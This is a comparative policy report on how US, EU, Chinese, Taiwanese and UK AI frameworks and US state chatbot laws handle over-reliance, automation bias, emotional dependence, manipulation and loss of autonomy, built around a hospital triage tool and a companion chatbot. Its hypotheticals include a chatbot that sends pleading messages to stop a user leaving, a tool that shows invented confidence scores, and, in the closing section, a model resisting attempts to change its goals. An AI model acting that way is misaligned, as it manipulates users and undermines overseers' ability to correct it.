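# How national AI risk frameworks treat human autonomy and over-reliance

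## The terms and the frameworks

An AI risk framework is a document in which a government, or a body working for one, sets out the harms it expects from artificial intelligence (AI) and how to address them. Such documents usually deal with discrimination, leaks of personal data and unsafe products. Many now also cover harms that arise when people trust AI when they should not, grow attached to it, or stop making decisions they once made themselves. The United States, the European Union (EU), China, Taiwan and the United Kingdom all accept that these harms can occur, but they differ on how to define them, who has to prevent them and whether anyone must measure them.

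The comparison uses two hypothetical situations throughout. In the first, a software tool in a hospital emergency department reads each arriving patient's symptoms and vital signs and proposes how urgently a doctor should see them. The nurses on duty accept its ranking without checking it. In the second, a lonely adult spends several hours a day talking to a companion chatbot, an AI product for ongoing personal conversation. These facts alone do not establish that anyone has been harmed, and the further facts needed to establish it depend on the type of harm.

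### What would count as each harm

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output or help when one's own judgement, or a check, would have served better. Whether the nurses' habit meets that definition depends on the alternative, so anyone measuring over-reliance has to specify what the alternative was. Suppose the tool ranks 95 patients in 100 correctly and a nurse working alone ranks 90 correctly. Accepting the tool's ranking is then better than ignoring it. But suppose also that nurses who look at each patient before confirming would catch three of the tool's five errors and wrongly overturn one correct ranking. They would get 97 right, two more than if they accepted every ranking unchecked. However, an extra minute per patient in a full waiting room delays everyone further back.

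Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system's output, even when it is wrong. It is a habit, whereas over-reliance is a use of AI that turned out worse than the alternative. A researcher could test for the bias by inserting incorrect rankings into a tool that ranks patients, then comparing how often nurses follow them with how often unaided nurses rank the same patients the same way. A nurse might have the bias for years without consequence because the tool happened to be right. Another might over-rely without having the bias, because the shift is too short-staffed to leave time for checking. Training might help the first nurse but would do little for the second.

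The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes the terms less sharply. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), in the generative AI volume known as NIST AI 600-1, treats over-reliance as an example of automation bias. It groups both under "human-AI configuration", NIST's term for how a person and an AI system are arranged or interact, and for the resulting risks.

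The same group includes algorithmic aversion, the opposite error, in which people reject AI help that would have improved their decision. Nurses would show aversion if they ignored the triage tool's alerts after one notorious mistake, including correct alerts about patients whose decline they would otherwise miss. Aversion matters for policy because a warning strong enough to stop nurses accepting bad rankings may also stop them accepting good ones.

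Deskilling is the loss of a person's or profession's ability to do a task through letting AI do it. It takes longer to appear, and the obvious test is to take the tool away. If the system fails one night and experienced nurses sort patients less well than they did before the hospital bought it, they have lost skill. A newly qualified nurse who has only worked with the tool has not lost any skill, but the profession may still end up with fewer people who can do the job unaided.

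Emotional dependence is attachment to an AI system strong enough to harm the user's wellbeing, relationships or choices. NIST calls it "emotional entanglement". The number of hours someone spends with a chatbot is weak evidence of it. A man who talks to a companion chatbot every evening, feels better for it and still sees his friends on Saturdays is attached but not dependent in this sense. If he stops answering his sister's calls, or cannot sleep when the service is down, he may have become dependent. The cause is hard to establish, because loneliness may have driven him to the chatbot and may also explain why he is withdrawing from other people.

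Manipulation is influence that changes a person's decision by bypassing or exploiting their judgement. If the company designed the chatbot to produce wounded, pleading messages whenever the man tries to log off, and he stays and pays for another month, it has manipulated him even if he is not dependent on the chatbot. He could also become dependent without being manipulated, on a product whose designers never tried to keep him there. In the hospital, a vendor would be manipulating nurses if it displayed invented confidence scores to discourage them from overriding the tool.

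Loss of autonomy, the broadest of these terms, is a decline in people's ability to make and carry out their own decisions. A man might ask a chatbot whether to change jobs, whom to see and how to vote, until he can no longer decide such things alone. A nurse might form a sound view of a patient but be unable to act on it, because hospital policy makes overriding an AI tool so burdensome that nobody does.

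Official texts often group these harms together. The AI risk classification framework from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), has a single risk type for "over-reliance and unsafe use", which covers both people who adopt AI advice unchecked in medicine, law or finance and people who become emotionally dependent on AI. A remedy for one of these problems would do little for the other.

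### Providers, deployers and the person in between

EU law divides responsibility according to what an organisation does with an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses it in its own work. Both definitions appear in the marked-up text of the EU AI Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The software company is the triage tool's provider and the hospital is its deployer. A hospital that built the tool for its own wards would be both. The chatbot company is also a provider, but the lonely adult is not a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. There is therefore no intermediary between him and the company with a professional duty to monitor how the chatbot affects him.

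That gap matters for human oversight, the remedy governments turn to most readily. Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, override or stop an AI system. This is easy to picture for the triage tool. A nurse sees which symptoms produced the ranking, has time to disagree, can change the order and can switch the tool off. Without the time or the explanation, a nurse still clicks "confirm" but oversees very little. For the companion chatbot, it is hard to say who the overseer would be, because the only person in the conversation is the one the rule is supposed to protect.

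### Guidance, law and instructions to ministries

The documents also differ in legal force. Some are voluntary guidance, which describes good practice that organisations are free to disregard. One is NIST AI 600-1, a companion to a general risk framework that NIST published in January 2023 for voluntary use. Another is China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a standards committee and the national computer emergency response centre released in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call it "not a binding regulatory document" but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

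China's Framework 2.0 listed addiction to human-like AI products among its risks, and the draft rules for companion services that followed in December 2025 addressed that concern, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The final measures took effect on 15 July 2026, ten months after the framework came out. Five agencies issued them, including the Cyberspace Administration, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

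China's measures on anthropomorphic interaction services are binding law, so a company that breaks them faces penalties. The term refers to companion services, which are AI products that offer sustained emotional interaction. The EU AI Act is also binding law, but some of its duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which are AI uses that carry extra legal duties because they could cause serious harm. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

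Taiwan has taken another approach, in which one part of government instructs another. Its AI Basic Act entered into force on 14 January 2026 (Tseng and Cheng, *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force*, 2026). The official text, the Presidential Office's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), contains a principle of human autonomy, but the principle guides the government in promoting AI and does not directly regulate companies. The classification framework of July 2026 sets out the steps each ministry must follow when it writes AI rules for its own sector. The framework itself places no duty on a hospital or a software firm, so a ministry would have to write any such duty into its rules.

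The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and relies on existing regulators, each applying the powers it already has in its own field.

| Framework | Date | Legal status | Whom it addresses | Its words for these harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: NIST AI 600-1 | July 2024 | Voluntary guidance | Organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate generative AI | "Automation bias", "over-reliance", "algorithmic aversion", "emotional entanglement" |
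| EU: AI Act | June 2024; amendments in force 27 July 2026 | Binding law; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Mainly providers and deployers | "Automation bias"; "manipulative or deceptive techniques" |
| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Mainly Chinese standards bodies, ministries and AI developers | "Addiction and dependence"; loss of "independent learning, research, and creative capacity" |
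| China: companion-service measures | Issued 10 April 2026; in force 15 July 2026 | Binding law | Mainly providers of companion services to the public in mainland China | "Emotional dependence or addiction"; "emotional manipulation"; "overdependence" |
| Taiwan: AI Basic Act | 14 January 2026 | Binding law, with principles for government | Government bodies | "Human autonomy" (人類自主) |
| Taiwan: AI risk classification framework | 7 July 2026 | Instructions to ministries | The ministry responsible for each sector | "Over-reliance and unsafe use" (過度依賴與不安全使用); "loss of human autonomy" (喪失人類自主性) |
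| United Kingdom: existing regulators | No single document | Existing law, sector by sector | Whoever each regulator already supervises | No common vocabulary |

### Where the frameworks part

Some of the differences in the table are only in wording, but three are substantive, and one of these is about whether human oversight works. The EU AI Act relies heavily on oversight for high-risk systems and calls for the people responsible to stay aware of their own automation bias. But the triage nurses who already provide that oversight are not checking. NIST attributes over-reliance partly to the technology's growing reliability, which makes the problem harder to fix because people using a tool that is seldom wrong have few reasons to look closely and little practice at spotting errors. A duty of oversight is worth having if people can catch the errors once they have time and training, but if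 they mostly cannot, the duty would do more good if it fell on whoever designs and tests the tool.

Governments disagree about whether the law should address emotional dependence at all. China's measures, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), forbid providers to induce emotional dependence and do not limit that ban to children. The EU Act prohibits certain harmful manipulation but has no equivalent ban on encouraging attachment. NIST addresses the subject in one cautious sentence. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), by the Fudan University researcher Xin Yanyan (辛艳艳), compares China's draft measures with laws in New York and California and attributes the disagreement to different views of the user. In Xin's reading, the American laws treat an adult's relationship with a chatbot as that adult's own choice and intervene only against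 extremes such as suicide and self-harm. The Chinese rules start from the user's vulnerability and treat the relationship as part of a wider social fabric that the state may protect. A lonely adult could fit either view, depending largely on whether his attachment reflects what he wants or what the product's design has done to him.

The frameworks also differ in what they mean by losing autonomy. Framework 2.0 asks that humans keep "the final decision-making authority" over AI systems, with emergency shut-offs for extreme situations, which concerns who controls the systems. It also raises concerns about learning and creative capacity, which are about what people can still do without AI. Taiwan's ministry uses two senses in one document. It defines loss of human autonomy mainly as what may follow when people hand important decisions to AI, or when AI takes decisions that affect human control.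 But its one example of serious harm under that heading is an AI system that steers people's votes, medical choices or major financial decisions without their informed consent, which is much closer to manipulation. Someone who knowingly lets a chatbot make his decisions until he can no longer decide anything without it fits the ministry's definition but not its example.

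## The United States and NIST's voluntary guidance

NIST lists twelve risks for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, but loss of autonomy is not among them. The closest is human-AI configuration, which concerns how well a particular person and a particular system work together. Under this approach, handing a decision to AI is not harmful in itself, but becomes harmful when the person trusts the system too much or too little, or grows attached to it in a damaging way.

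### The case for leaving it to the organisation

A good argument for this approach is that how far a nurse should rely on a triage tool depends on the nurse as well as the tool. Suppose two hospitals buy the same product. At the first, nurses accept every ranking, including errors they could easily have caught. At the second, the tool once ranked a heart attack too low, and the nurses have overruled it so often since that they do worse than if they had followed it. A national rule requiring nurses to be more sceptical would help the first hospital and harm the second. Each hospital can find out which problem it has, because it holds the patient records and knows its own staff.

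NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) does not specify how much risk is acceptable, which NIST regards as "highly contextual and application and use-case specific". NIST advises organisations to follow any limits already set by law or professional rules, and to define reasonable ones where none exist. It also observes that in some perceptual tasks, an AI system can amplify human bias, so that the person and the system together make more biased decisions than either would alone. A well-organised pairing, however, can perform better overall.

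NIST's argument is weaker when an organization benefits from over-reliance. A hospital that knows its nurses are not checking the triage tool's output may also like how quickly they clear the waiting room. The company behind a companion chatbot has the fullest record of how the lonely adult uses it, but has a reason not to look for harm if longer use earns it more money. The argument is stronger for the triage tool than for the chatbot because hospitals answer to patients, professional bodies and the courts for bad triage.

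### The four functions in a hospital

NIST divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing means setting policies and deciding who is responsible for what, and it continues throughout the other three. One entry, GOVERN 3.2, calls for policies that define people's roles in "human-AI configurations and oversight of AI systems". To follow this entry, the hospital would decide whether the tool's ranking is the default or a second opinion, and who may overrule the ranking.

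Mapping establishes the context, including who will use the system, on whom, and where it is likely to fail. MAP 3.4 covers operators' proficiency with the system, and MAP 3.5 covers the process for human oversight. If the tool does badly with small children, for instance, the hospital would find out whether the night staff know that. It could also decide at this stage not to use the tool.

The other two functions are measuring and managing. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, an explainer by the privacy group EPIC, describes measuring as efforts to assess and quantify risks, and managing as active steps to reduce them. The hospital might compare triage decisions made with and without the tool, then retrain the nurses, redesign the screen or withdraw the product. NIST accepts that such comparisons need a human baseline and that baselines are hard to standardise, because AI systems perform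 tasks differently from people. It also says that the actions in its guidance are not a checklist, so a hospital could choose only some of them.

NIST's appendix on human-AI interaction describes configurations that range from fully manual to fully autonomous. In between, a system might pass a decision to a human expert or offer an additional opinion. Some systems, such as a model that improves video compression, may need no oversight. NIST acknowledged in 2023 that much remained unknown, writing that the degree to which people have the power and the incentive to challenge AI output "requires further studies". It suggested collecting data on how often, and why, people overrule AI systems in use. It also left the framework's effectiveness to be evaluated later, and expects to hold a formal review with the AI community by 2028.

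### Human-AI configuration in AI 600-1

AI 600-1 applies the same four functions to generative AI. It clearly covers the companion chatbot, but it covers the triage tool only if that tool uses a generative model. Otherwise, the hospital would work from the general framework.

NIST's category of human-AI configuration includes inappropriate anthropomorphism, in which a person treats the system as if it were human, along with aversion, automation bias, over-reliance and emotional entanglement. NIST does not attribute these problems to the person or the software alone, which fits the argument for managing the two together.

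The fuller discussion, in section 2.7, is only three short paragraphs long and begins with aversion. NIST warns that experts who do not know how AI systems work may avoid them unnecessarily and so deprive themselves or others of the benefits. Its references include a 2014 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, much as the nurses at the second hospital did. Listing aversion as a risk matters in practice because a hospital worried about both aversion and over-reliance would have to check whether overrides were right before treating a rise in them as progress.

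NIST also discusses over-reliance, and says people may wrongly judge AI content to be better than content from other sources. It warns that automation bias can make other risks worse, including confabulation, in which a model confidently produces false content. For example, a false summary of a patient's history does more damage if the doctor reading it has stopped questioning such summaries.

In its only sentence on emotional entanglement, NIST writes that there "may also be concerns" about it and that it "could lead to negative psychological impacts". NIST does not explain how entanglement develops, who is most at risk or when attachment becomes harmful, so a company would get almost no help from this passage in judging whether a lonely customer has a problem. NIST knew about companion products, since its references include a paper on the companion app Replika.

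In a footnote, NIST offers "one possible way" to sort its twelve risks, partly derived from an international scientific report published by the UK. It places human-AI configuration under misuse by humans, or malicious use, alongside information security and chemical and biological weapons. This makes the category harder to interpret, because it also covers a nurse who trusts a usually accurate tool and a man who has grown fond of a chatbot. The grouping implies that the user has done something wrong, while NIST's own definition attributes the harm to the arrangement between the person and the AI system. The footnote deserves limited weight, because NIST adds that some risks cut across the groups, and most of its suggested actions are for organisations.

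More importantly, AI 600-1 covers only risks for which evidence existed when NIST wrote it in 2024, and excludes speculative risks from more advanced future systems. This kept the document grounded but left out the possibility that people would gradually stop making their own decisions as AI became able to make more of them.

### What the 58 actions would have an organisation do

AI 600-1 contains 212 suggested actions, each with an ID and tags showing which risks it addresses. NIST tags 58 of them, more than a quarter, with human-AI configuration: 14 under govern, 10 under map, 23 under measure and 11 under manage. But few of the 58 deal directly with the harms in the definition.

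GV-1.7-002 lists factors to consider when retiring an AI system, including users' emotional entanglement with it, and is the only one of the 58 to mention such entanglement. A company closing its companion service, for example, should think about customers who will miss it. GV-3.2-003 calls for policies on acceptable use, including the kinds of query an application should refuse. The chatbot company might use it to decide whether its product should advise someone to leave a spouse.

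MP-3.4-005 comes closest to measuring over-reliance. It suggests continually tracking the outcomes of human-AI configurations, which for a hospital could mean recording what happened to patients when nurses accepted or rejected a ranking. NIST does not specify a metric, a threshold or how often to check. MS-2.5-004 is more concrete and suggests documenting human-like features in an interface, such as human images or mentions of feelings. A chatbot company could document all of these features without learning whether any customer had become dependent.

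MG-3.2-008 suggests that human moderators review generated content where appropriate, including in settings where models perform poorly. Such review would catch some bad output, but the triage nurses stopped checking because their tool usually performs well.

None of the 212 actions mentions automation bias by name or recommends measuring how often people accept wrong output. Two of the most relevant actions lack the human-AI configuration tag, so a hospital searching the tables by that tag would miss them. GV-1.3-001 lists algorithmic aversion and emotional entanglement among the things to consider when sorting systems into risk tiers. MS-4.2-004 suggests recording the cases in which people override an AI system, which NIST had said in 2023 might be useful data. But NIST tags it as an information-integrity measure and suggests checking whether the overrides relate to content provenance,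 meaning where a piece of digital content came from.

This is probably because the actions mainly reflect the subjects that NIST's public working group concentrated on: governance, content provenance, pre-release testing and incident disclosure. Several of the 58 concern whether users understand where content comes from. NIST said it might add more actions later.

### A revision aimed at other subjects

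The White House ordered changes to the framework in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, but for other reasons. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) still listed the revision as a task in March, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which carries news from April 2026, describes the 2023 text as "being revised". NIST says it will update the Playbook, a companion set of voluntary suggestions, only after it revises the framework. It appears not to have released a revised framework by early December 2026.

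The revision could still affect human-AI configuration, although it is not one of the three subjects. GOVERN 3.2, the entry on roles and oversight, belongs to a category whose heading is about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. NIST could easily remove the heading and keep the entry, which does not mention diversity, but cutting the whole category would remove the framework's clearest instruction on who oversees what.

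NIST wrote AI 600-1 under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration rescinded on 20 January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*. NIST still lists the document among its publications.

According to the same handbook, the government also renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and shifted its mission towards standards, national security and competitiveness. NIST lists measurement practice and evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek among CAISI's recent work. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory leads the framework, which has always expected each organisation to manage its own risks, so the change did not leave over-reliance and emotional dependence without anyone responsible for them. But no part of NIST appears to be responsible for finding out how often these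 harms occur, although a separate report, NIST AI 800-4, deals with monitoring AI systems in use.

NIST's other recent publications concentrate on security. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (NIST, 2026), where SI stands for "super intelligence", reports on a meeting of more than 400 participants about attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. In November, NIST (2026) followed it with a draft on attacks against AI agents. This focus can miss over-reliance, because a person could become dependent on a chatbot that nobody had attacked and that worked as its maker intended.

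### Companion chatbots in the states

Some state laws offer a legal defence to firms that follow NIST's guidance. States have gone further on companion chatbots, imposing duties of their own. State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares these laws.

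All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system and to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to help. Ten add duties towards minors, which generally include reasonable measures against sexual content, rewards that keep a child talking, and emotional manipulation and dependency, such as a chatbot discouraging a child from seeking help from adults.

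| State | Status | Extra duties towards minors | Notable provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | In force | No | Disclosure and crisis procedures only |
| California (SB 243) | In force | Yes | A second law, signed in September 2026, extends it |
| Hawaii | In force | Yes | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts |
| Colorado | 2027 | Yes | Providers must make reasonable efforts to estimate age |
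| Connecticut | 2027 | Yes | No offering minors a chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Georgia | 2027 | Yes | Age estimation, in proportion to the risk of sexual content |
| Oregon | 2027 | Yes | Clinical best practice for users who remain suicidal |
| Washington | 2027 | Yes | Chatbots may not claim to be human to any user |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | No | Disclosure and crisis procedures |
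| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Yes | Broad definition covering any bot that simulates human conversation |

These laws protect the lonely adult much less than they would a lonely teenager. His provider must tell him that the chatbot is an AI and must respond if he mentions suicide. If he stops seeing his friends, most of the dependency provisions do not apply, because they cover only users the provider knows, or has reason to know, are minors.

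California's newer law may change that indirectly. On 10 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which is named for a teenager who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT. It requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*), so adults would also receive those protections if their provider chose not to check ages. Newsom signed it in a package of child-protection bills that also limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The law could become a national standard, according to Forlini (2026) in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*.

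Each law's effect depends heavily on which products it covers. Most of the twelve apply only to chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations, so whether they cover general-purpose assistants is open to argument. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules in ways that exempt some of their key products. Such a law could regulate a small companion app but exempt an assistant that far more people talk to about their troubles.

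The state laws barely address over-reliance at work, and all except Hawaii's exempt chatbots that serve business purposes or other narrow functions. The most relevant provisions restrict chatbots from posing as professionals. Several laws bar a chatbot from presenting itself as a mental health professional, and Colorado's extends this to other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys. Tobey and colleagues read these rules as reflecting a concern that users may place too much trust in AI that appears to give professional advice. The rules address misplaced trust caused by a false credential, but they would not help nurses who trust an honestly labelled tool too much because it is usually right.

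### Federal inquiries and attempts to override the states

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The companies included OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies. The commission used its power to study an industry, which requires companies to answer even when they aren't accused of breaking the law. NIST, by contrast, can only suggest that companies collect such information.

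The federal government has also tried to restrain state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December the White House issued an executive order against state laws that obstruct federal AI policy (also recorded in the AI Governance Handbook). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding the chatbot laws would require an act of Congress or a court ruling. California enacted Adam's Law nine months after the order.

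The order directed officials to draft a proposal for Congress that would override state AI laws but keep child-safety protections. Such a law would probably preserve most state measures on dependency, since these mainly protect minors. The disclosure and crisis rules that protect adults would be more likely to be overridden.

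## The European Union's duties on oversight and manipulation

The EU treats autonomy as a matter of fundamental rights, which implies that taking a decision away from someone can wrong them even if a machine would have decided just as well. In its first article, the AI Act commits to "human-centric and trustworthy" AI and to protecting the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, warns of AI techniques that push people into decisions in a way that "subverts and impairs their autonomy, decision-making and free choices".

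The argument for binding law is that people often cannot protect that right themselves. A patient in the emergency department did not choose the triage tool and cannot inspect it. The lonely adult cannot see which chatbot designs the company tested on its customers or why it kept the one he uses. NIST lets each organisation decide how to handle such risks, even if it profits from them. EU law instead puts duties on the companies that control a system's design and the employers that use it.

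A weakness of rights-based laws is that they tend to specify what a person must be able to do but not how often they must succeed. The Act requires that a nurse be able to overrule the triage tool, but it sets no limit on how many wrong rankings nurses may accept. Its oversight article also does not mention algorithmic aversion, so a hospital whose nurses overrule the tool far too often could still comply.

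### Oversight of high-risk systems

The triage tool is a high-risk system because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. Article 14 therefore requires the company that makes the tool to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. For example, the company should expect that on a busy night some nurses will confirm a ranking without looking at the patient, even if the instructions tell them to look first.

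Under Article 14(4), the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias (Article 14(4)(b)), particularly where a system makes recommendations for a person to decide on, as the triage tool does.

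This duty is unusual because it falls on a software company but concerns a nurse's state of mind. The company might display a warning on the screen, supply a training module, or redesign the tool so that the nurse enters her own ranking before seeing the machine's. The Act does not specify which of these measures to use, and whether awareness changes behaviour is a separate, empirical question.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Article 14(5) generally forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act contains no comparable procedure for triage, where a second check on every patient would take time that an emergency department may not have.

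Under Article 26, the hospital itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Arguably, a nurse lacks that authority if her manager reprimands her for slowing the queue, and lacks that support if she has twenty seconds per patient. But the article leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff and sets no minimum time for a review. The hospital must also monitor how the tool performs and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Those logs could show how often nurses changed a ranking, although Article 26 does not require the hospital to count these changes.

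### Later dates and an unfinished standard

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in products covered by EU safety law. A triage tool that is also a medical device could be high-risk on both grounds, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

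Even then, the rules will not cover many existing systems. According to Mayer Brown, systems already in service before the new dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The firm finds it unclear whether the postponement extends to public authorities. A private hospital that installed the tool in November 2027 and left it unchanged could use it for years without the Article 14 design duties ever applying.

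| Provision | Who must act | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Support staff in developing AI literacy | February 2025; weaker wording from 27 July 2026 |
| Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Anyone who markets or uses the system | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of listed vulnerabilities | February 2025 |
| Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design that people can effectively oversee | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
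| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Competent overseers with authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact with people | Tell users that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |

The EU postponed the duties largely to allow time for harmonised standards, technical documents from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows one can presume that it meets the matching part of the law. The two bodies have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. They missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for the AI Act standards, and in October 2025 they adopted faster procedures, aiming to have the main ones available by the end of 2026. Until the oversight standard is finished and the Commission has published a reference to it, each company must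 work out for itself what Article 14(4)(b) requires of a screen or a training course.

In the meantime, the hospital's main obligation under the Act is AI literacy, which covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. Before the Omnibus weakened this duty, Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. The amended text, as Osborne Clarke reproduce it, requires measures "to support the development" of literacy and explicitly does not require anyone to guarantee a specific level. A hospital that ran one short course on automation bias would probably comply, even if its nurses went on confirming every ranking. The change is defensible because an employer can offer training but cannot ensure that staff absorb it.

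The duty in Article 4 also covers only staff and others who operate AI systems on an organisation's behalf, even though the Act's definition of AI literacy mentions people affected by AI. The chatbot company is therefore required to help its employees, but not its customers, understand AI.

### What the manipulation bans require

Article 5 prohibits some practices whether or not the system is high-risk. Two of these bans concern autonomy, and the companion chatbot example shows how much each requires. Suppose again that the company designed the chatbot to send hurt, pleading messages when the man tries to log off, and that he pays for another month.

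The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if the technique is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The pleading messages may well qualify, since the company wrote them to make leaving feel cruel. If nobody wrote them and the model learned in training that pleading keeps people talking, it is debatable whether they are "purposefully" manipulative.

The technique must also have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the man's behaviour by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision. Because the effect is enough, a regulator need not prove that the company intended the distortion. The distortion must also cause him to take a decision he would not otherwise have taken. Renewing a subscription is such a decision, but slowly losing touch with friends over a year is harder to fit because he may never have decided to do it.

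Finally, the result must be significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. One month's fee is unlikely to be enough. A serious decline in his mental health could be enough, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot caused it, rather than the loneliness he started with.

The ban also applies when the harm falls on someone other than the person deceived, so it covers some workplace tools. A vendor whose triage tool showed nurses invented confidence scores would be using a deceptive technique, and any harm would probably fall on a patient. The ban does not cover over-reliance without manipulation, such as when nurses stop checking a non-deceptive tool because it is nearly always right. The Act leaves such cases to its rules on human oversight and AI literacy.

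Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a person's vulnerability, by any technique, if they materially distort the person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. But the vulnerability must come from age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", a phrase the Commission interprets narrowly in its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. It accepts that temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count, but excludes loneliness because people can experience it whatever their circumstances. It leaves the exploitation of loneliness to Article 5(1)(a), under which a regulator has to prove that the system uses a manipulative or deceptive technique.

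The guidelines warn that companion-like products for children that simulate human emotional responses can exploit a child's vulnerability by fostering unhealthy attachment, and that the psychological harm may be significant and long-lasting. For adults, they do not treat a warm, human-like manner as manipulation in itself. Their account of significant harm helps adults more, because it includes psychological harm and effects that build up over time. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could read either ban more broadly.

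### Why a companion chatbot is not high-risk

The AI Act classifies systems by their use, and neither companionship nor emotional attachment is on its list of high-risk uses. A company can therefore sell a chatbot that many adults come to depend on without having to meet the design duties of Article 14, maintain a risk management system or report serious incidents, all of which the Act requires for high-risk systems. Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that the Act was not written with people's relationships with conversational AI in mind. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes the obligations on ordinary chatbots as minimal.

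A companion can still become high-risk because the Act's list includes emotion recognition, defined as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Measurements of a person's voice can be biometric data, but typed words are not. If the company intends its chatbot to detect sadness in the man's voice, the high-risk duties could apply. They would not apply to a text-only version that inferred sadness from his messages, however attached he became. The company could also avoid the duties by removing the voice feature, without making the product any less absorbing.

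The rule that most clearly applies to the chatbot is the disclosure duty in Article 50(1), which requires providers to design systems that interact with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Omnibus did not change the starting date of 2 August 2026. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's final guidelines, adopted on 20 July 2026, also require AI agents to disclose on whose behalf they are acting. Disclosure protects people from mistaking a machine for a person, but it does little for users who have always known they are talking to AI and may prefer it for that reason. Unlike the twelve American state laws on companion chatbots, the AI Act does not add a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm.

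### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Many companion products run on large models that other companies develop, and the Act regulates those models separately. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of these models can comply. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk". The chapter names four risks that developers must always assess, two of which concern human control over decisions.

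The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasises influence over several turns of conversation that people cannot reasonably detect. A chatbot that quietly changed how millions of users voted would be a clear example, unlike one that persuaded a single man to keep his subscription. Using the same tactic on millions of customers would come closer.

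Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It concerns the model's behaviour, such as whether it resists attempts to change its goals. Over-reliance is a different problem and can occur even when anyone could switch the model off, for example if nurses in a hospital stop questioning it.

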